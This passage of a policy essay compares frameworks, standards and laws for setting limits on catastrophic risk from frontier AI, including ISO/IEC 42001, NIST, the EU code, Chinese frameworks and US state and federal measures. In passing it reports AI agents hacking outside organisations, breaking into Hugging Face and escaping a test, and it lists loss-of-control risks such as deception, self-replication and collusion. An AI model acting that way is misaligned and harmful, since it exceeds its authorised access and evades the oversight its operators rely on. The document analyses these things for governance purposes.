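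Enforcement began quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, Uuk (2026) covered the Commission's questions to the two companies in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

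Euronews reports that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers loss of control in cases like these, where a model escapes from a test. The code seems to cover them, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and the break-in at Hugging Face seems to qualify. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so if the Act does not cover models under test, the Office might be unable to penalise a company for what such a model did.

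A more basic weakness is that the EU AI Office has to judge each company largely by the company's own criteria. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers make important decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help the Office compare two companies' tiers, but not determine which tier was low enough.

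The code specifies responsibilities for managing risk in more detail than it does risk limits. Like SaferAI's framework, it separates the roles of risk ownership, monitoring, oversight and assurance. One way to satisfy this requirement is to appoint a senior executive who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products. The wording is still open to interpretation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis and a checklist to help companies apply it.

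#### The code against the four tests

The general standards cover more organisations than the EU code does. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework apply to all kinds of AI, whereas the code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and the law behind it applies only to providers that serve the EU market. For those models, however, the code does much more to name the risks. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. NIST covers weapons in one document and control incidents in another, so a developer who follows only one could miss the risk covered in the other.

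ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the EU code all let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so they differ less on limits than they first appear to. But the EU code requires a measurable capability tier, a safety margin and a justification that a regulator will read, while a criterion under ISO/IEC 42001 can be as vague as a score below 10, and NIST asks only for a written tolerance. NIST's instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present is more direct than anything in the code, but nobody can enforce it.

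The EU code's greatest advantage is that outsiders test the model itself and a regulator can act on the results. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines whether Larkspur follows its own procedure, and NIST's framework doesn't require any outside examination. The code allows signatories to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could probably reuse some of its work on roles, resources and internal audits, but would have to write its risk tiers from scratch.

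### The industry's contribution

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the distinctive task of frontier safety frameworks as preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. The Forum accepts that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some severe risks, and presents these frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny on top of a company's ordinary policies. Critics of the general standards make a similar argument, but here it comes from companies that hold certificates for one of those standards.

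Chin (2025) writes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the Forum's members agree on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The EU's list also includes harmful manipulation. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, and links developers' usual capability tests to the sudden kind only. A slow transfer of important decisions to AI systems might never trigger a threshold based on those tests.

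The Forum is cautious about fixed thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that it has noted such thresholds could disadvantage a company if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several developers have written this concern into their policies. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk.

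The worry about competitors is valid, because a careful company does not make anybody safer by losing its customers to a reckless one. But a threshold that moves with the least careful competitor has the same weakness as the moving baselines for marginal risk. The Forum's objection therefore supports a common threshold better than a flexible one.

### Chinese frameworks

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Researchers have used it to examine seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion. The last four all concern loss of control, which the framework breaks down further than the EU's list of four risks does.

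Developers analyse a threat by considering where the model is used, where the threat comes from and which capability makes it possible. They then compare the model with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. If the model is below the yellow line, the company can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If it is between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If it is beyond the red line, the company should suspend development or deployment.

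The yellow line gives a company time to prepare. If Larkspur set a red line at a 30-point rise in novices' success and a yellow line at 15 points, it could begin work on safeguards one or two models before it needed them. The Berkeley group's advice to set thresholds well short of disaster also gives companies time to prepare, but having two lines makes it harder to treat an early warning as permission to continue.

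China also has a national AI Safety Governance Framework for AI in general. Chin describes a version that separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models and data, from the cyber, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks that arise from its use. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. This gives loss of control more prominence than it has in ISO/IEC 42001, but the principle sets no threshold and the framework is not legally binding.

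### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Risks named | Who sets the limit | Binding or voluntary | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley profile | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and others | The developer, taking account of wider views of unacceptable risk | Voluntary | Independent testers where appropriate |
| SaferAI framework | All relevant risks in published research, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | A regulator in principle, the developer until then | Voluntary | Independent evaluators and auditors, with no regulator to insist on them |
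| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The developer, in measurable tiers set in advance | Voluntary code, binding duties under the AI Act | Independent evaluators and the AI Office |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour | The developer | Voluntary | No regulator behind it |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and several forms of loss of control | The developer, using yellow and red lines | Voluntary | No regulator behind it |
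| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | A broad range, including loss of control | No numerical limit | Voluntary guidance | No licence depends on it |

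## Should the general standards be changed, or the gap filled elsewhere?

Committees could usefully make a few changes to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework now, mainly about who accepts a risk and who can see the criteria. But a limit on catastrophic risk needs a document that covers only frontier models and an authority that can enforce it on developers. US lawmakers and federal agencies have started work on both, but the federal measures adopted so far are mostly voluntary, and the main one is secret and concerns hacking.

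### What the state laws require

Two American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to explain what they do with national and international standards. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, the first of which is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

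The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, and it does not require a certificate. A company could arguably satisfy the wording by explaining that it borrows very little from standards. But the company must comply with what it publishes, so a published promise to follow a standard becomes a legal duty. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer whose model helps novices plan how to produce a pathogen, wrote in its framework that it carries out the impact assessments in ISO/IEC 42001. Skipping one would then break California law as well as put its certificate at risk.

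The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same duty. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten matters, with standards again first. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York copied these requirements from California. The governor signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

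An earlier version of the RAISE Act went further. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) praised it for requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court, rather than the developer, could have decided what it meant. The amendments repealed that text and replaced it with duties to publish and report.

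Both laws define the dangers more clearly than the general standards do. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot claim this exception because a rival's model already reveals the information.

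Neither state sets a threshold, so each company still chooses its own. ISO/IEC 42001 allowed both the strict Larkspur and the lax one to keep their criteria private. Under the state laws, both would have to publish their thresholds if they had enough revenue, although they could redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger public safety. If Larkspur replaced its strict release rule with a lenient scoring table after a worrying trial, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

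The penalties are small. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums equal 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue.

California also relies on standards to keep its law up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change definitions such as "frontier model" to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards", among other things. It must consider similar thresholds in international standards for managing catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain no such thresholds, so the department will have to look for them elsewhere.

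California and New York may also accept federal guidance in place of their own rules for reporting serious incidents, if the guidance is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose the federal guidance would break state law whenever it failed to follow it. A voluntary NIST document could become binding this way, but it would need a reporting deadline comparable to California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours.

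### How developers cite the standards

Developers mention the general standards when explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and the EU's code of practice, describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001 and NIST's framework, but OpenAI set the limits itself. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for weapons when it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI could not have taken this fixed baseline from either standard. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory".

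OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to the OECD, describes the same division. The company's general risk management follows ISO 27001 (the information security standard) and NIST, while its AI-specific considerations come partly from its own Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic announced that its ISO/IEC 42001 certification "underscores our commitment to AI safety", and hoped that it would give the public further assurance of that commitment. An auditor can find some evidence of commitment in a company's procedures. But certification to this standard does not involve checking whether the models are dangerous, and a member of the public could easily conclude that it does.

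### Amending the general standards

The best reason to change ISO/IEC 42001 itself is that companies already use it. Several frontier developers hold certificates and undergo regular audits, and the state laws give developers a reason to cite the standard. A new clause would apply to all of these companies without requiring a new institution.

Most users of the standard don't need rules about pathogens, but a clause can be conditional, like the existing one on climate change. A similar sentence could require each organisation to determine whether its models could contribute to mass casualties or evade their operators' control. Larkspur would have to answer yes, and further requirements could then apply to it but not to a firm that sorts job applications, which would answer no.

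Those requirements need not contain a number. The committee could require that:

- someone with no responsibility for launching the product accepts any residual risk of mass casualties
- the developer publishes its criteria for such risks
- the developer does not loosen those criteria between testing a model and deciding whether to release it.

None of these changes depends on better science. They would stop Larkspur's head of product from approving the launch alone and stop the company from switching to the scoring table after its trial. But if Larkspur had used the scoring table from the start, it could still release the model.

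NIST is already revising its framework and could make an even simpler change. The instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present is now in the opening chapter. NIST could move it into the Core, beside the decision on whether to proceed, where compliance teams would be much more likely to see it.

The main argument against putting anything more technical into these documents is that they are revised too slowly to keep up. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so on ISO's usual five-year cycle it would be reviewed around the end of 2028. A committee can start earlier, but it still has to draft, consult and vote. NIST's 2024 reassurance about biological weapons shows how quickly a technical judgement can become outdated. Rules about who signs off and who is told should last much longer.

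### A separate standard for frontier models

A committee writing only for frontier developers could state which dangers to test for, how long testers need and what evidence a developer must keep. The American National Standards Institute's invitation in June 2026 to help write a framework for the most advanced systems was a step in this direction. In 2024, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, agree on the most important activities and develop a detailed catalogue of controls for them.

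Another project comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. This could make assessments easier to compare, but more precise conformity checks will not add a limit if the underlying standard doesn't set one.

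European standards are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The committee responsible, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has mainly been drafting standards for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These include its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on its code of practice.

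#### Who would write it

The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. OpenAI, for example, takes part in NIST's AI consortium and in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. It also helped found the Frontier Model Forum and Appia. Developers' participation is useful because a committee without them might require tests that do not work or miss a danger that only developers have seen.

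The same companies would bear the cost of a strict rule. Standards bodies work by consensus, so a well-organised group that objects strongly to a clause can often delay or soften it. If a committee cannot agree on a specific limit, it can usually agree on vaguer wording such as "appropriate".

The California law requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but the industry decides what those are. If all the large developers agreed that a scoring table was best practice, Larkspur could cite that agreement to defend its own table.

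Developers could still advise on tests and safeguards. But an engineer who knows how to measure whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen has no special authority to decide how many deaths the public should risk.

#### Is the science ready?

Standardising too early can make a bad method hard to replace. If a standard named one benchmark of hacking skill, developers might train their models to do well or badly on it, and newer models might soon reach the top score anyway.

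The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a plan for federal rules, notes that the plan's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. There are also no agreed measures of loss of control and no certified assessors. The Institute expects all of this to take years to build.

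This objection is strong against a finished technical standard in 2027, but weaker against a partial one. OpenAI lists what it thinks evaluators increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A standard could require these disclosures now without choosing any particular test. Outsiders could then see, for example, that Larkspur had tested its model for two days without internet access, and take that into account when judging the result.

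Developers also rely on the same immature science when they decide whether to release a model. A public authority could start with the strictest of the companies' existing tiers and revise them as the evidence improved. Its first limits might be poor, but waiting would leave the companies' own limits in place.

### Profiles and codes that change quickly

The main advantage of profiles and codes is that they can be produced quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices for such incidents that October. The agencies drew on NIST's general cybersecurity guidance, marked which parts applied, and added what was new about AI agents. They expect the details to keep changing as the technology advances. This is a good model for supplementing a general standard, because the standard and the supplement can each be revised at their own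 pace.

Developers like this approach too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can update standards as new evidence emerges. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law preserves flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. That argument has merit, because a law that required a particular filter or training method would soon be out of date. But SB 53 also lets developers choose the goal those measures should meet, and flexibility about methods is most useful when the goal is already fixed.

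Agencies that can tighten a document in three months can also abandon it quickly, as NIST's stalled drafts on misuse suggest. The EU reduces this danger by backing its code with a law.

Laws can also be slow to update. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 on this point because a state agency can recommend new definitions but cannot adopt them. The group would let federal agencies start a formal process for setting standards and require companies to meet them. Congress would decide once that limits must exist and who sets them, and the agency could then revise the limits without a new Act.

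### Limits set by governments

The argument for government limits is mainly about legitimacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits. They cite whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents as evidence that voluntary transparency is not enough, but they do not propose a limit in the letter.

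The usual objections, both partly true, are that governments know less than developers and may act for political reasons. But governments hold intelligence on possible attackers and can demand information from companies. A new administration can weaken a limit for political reasons as easily as strengthen it, which is a reason to make setting one a duty in legislation.

#### Executive Order 14409

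The federal government has already set up one process for drawing such a line. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials develops a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
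2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those that reach a classified threshold.
3. The government asks participating developers to give it access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, before wider release.

A public authority sets this threshold, which is more than ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework provides. But crossing it triggers a period of access rather than a halt, and participation is voluntary. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so Larkspur's model could help novices with a pathogen without coming near the threshold.

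The White House followed with a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It announced the final version on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. More than five weeks later, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework, so no customer or researcher could use it to judge a model.

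The Federation's main criticism is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision.

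These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. They would be less independent of the government. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but an assessor that relies on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to tell one of the department's agencies that its benchmark is wrong.

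#### What has to stay secret

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of which laboratory steps a model can help with might show an attacker the most useful questions to ask it. Once test questions are published, developers can also train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores less meaningful.

This argument applies much more strongly to the contents of a test than to the limit. The government could publish a rule that no company may sell a model that gives novices substantial help with a pandemic pathogen, along with the safeguards required below that level, and show the test tasks only to cleared assessors. The state laws already take a somewhat similar approach. A developer may redact its published framework for public safety, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the full version for five years.

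#### The September accord and the bills in Congress

The White House has also made a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord dates from 29 September and has no penalties for missed deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Each company has until 31 December to hire an external safety auditor. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

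The companies are to hire auditors before the control standards exist, so until at least January an auditor may have little to apply except the company's own framework and the general standards.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They differ on standards:

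- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan discussion draft, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also allow limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before release. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also use independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

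Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. That is still probably faster than the next review of ISO/IEC 42001, but none of the bills has passed.

#### Hazard levels

The most direct proposal for a common limit came in November in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline with no legislative text. Its starting complaint is that each company decides for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Nuclear facilities, by contrast, fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards.

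Under the proposal, NIST would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, much as bank examiners work inside banks. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check the safeguards while the companies build their models.

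A hazard level is a capability threshold set by someone other than the developer, so Larkspur could not lower the requirements by rewriting its scoring table. The agencies involved also know more about pathogens and attackers than a standards committee would.

Six months is very short, because there is little agreement on how to measure loss of control. For that danger, the agencies would probably have to define the first levels by describing abilities in words, as OpenAI's tiers do, and set a cautious rule for inconclusive tests. The task is easier for biological weapons, because developers have been running trials with novices for years and the agencies could start with those results.

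The outline is least clear about what happens when a company falls short. It describes penalties for contractors that conceal serious risks in AI for defence, but it does not specify whether an examiner could stop the sale of a civilian model. Larkspur's examiner might find the filter too weak for the model's level and report it, but have no power to prevent the launch.
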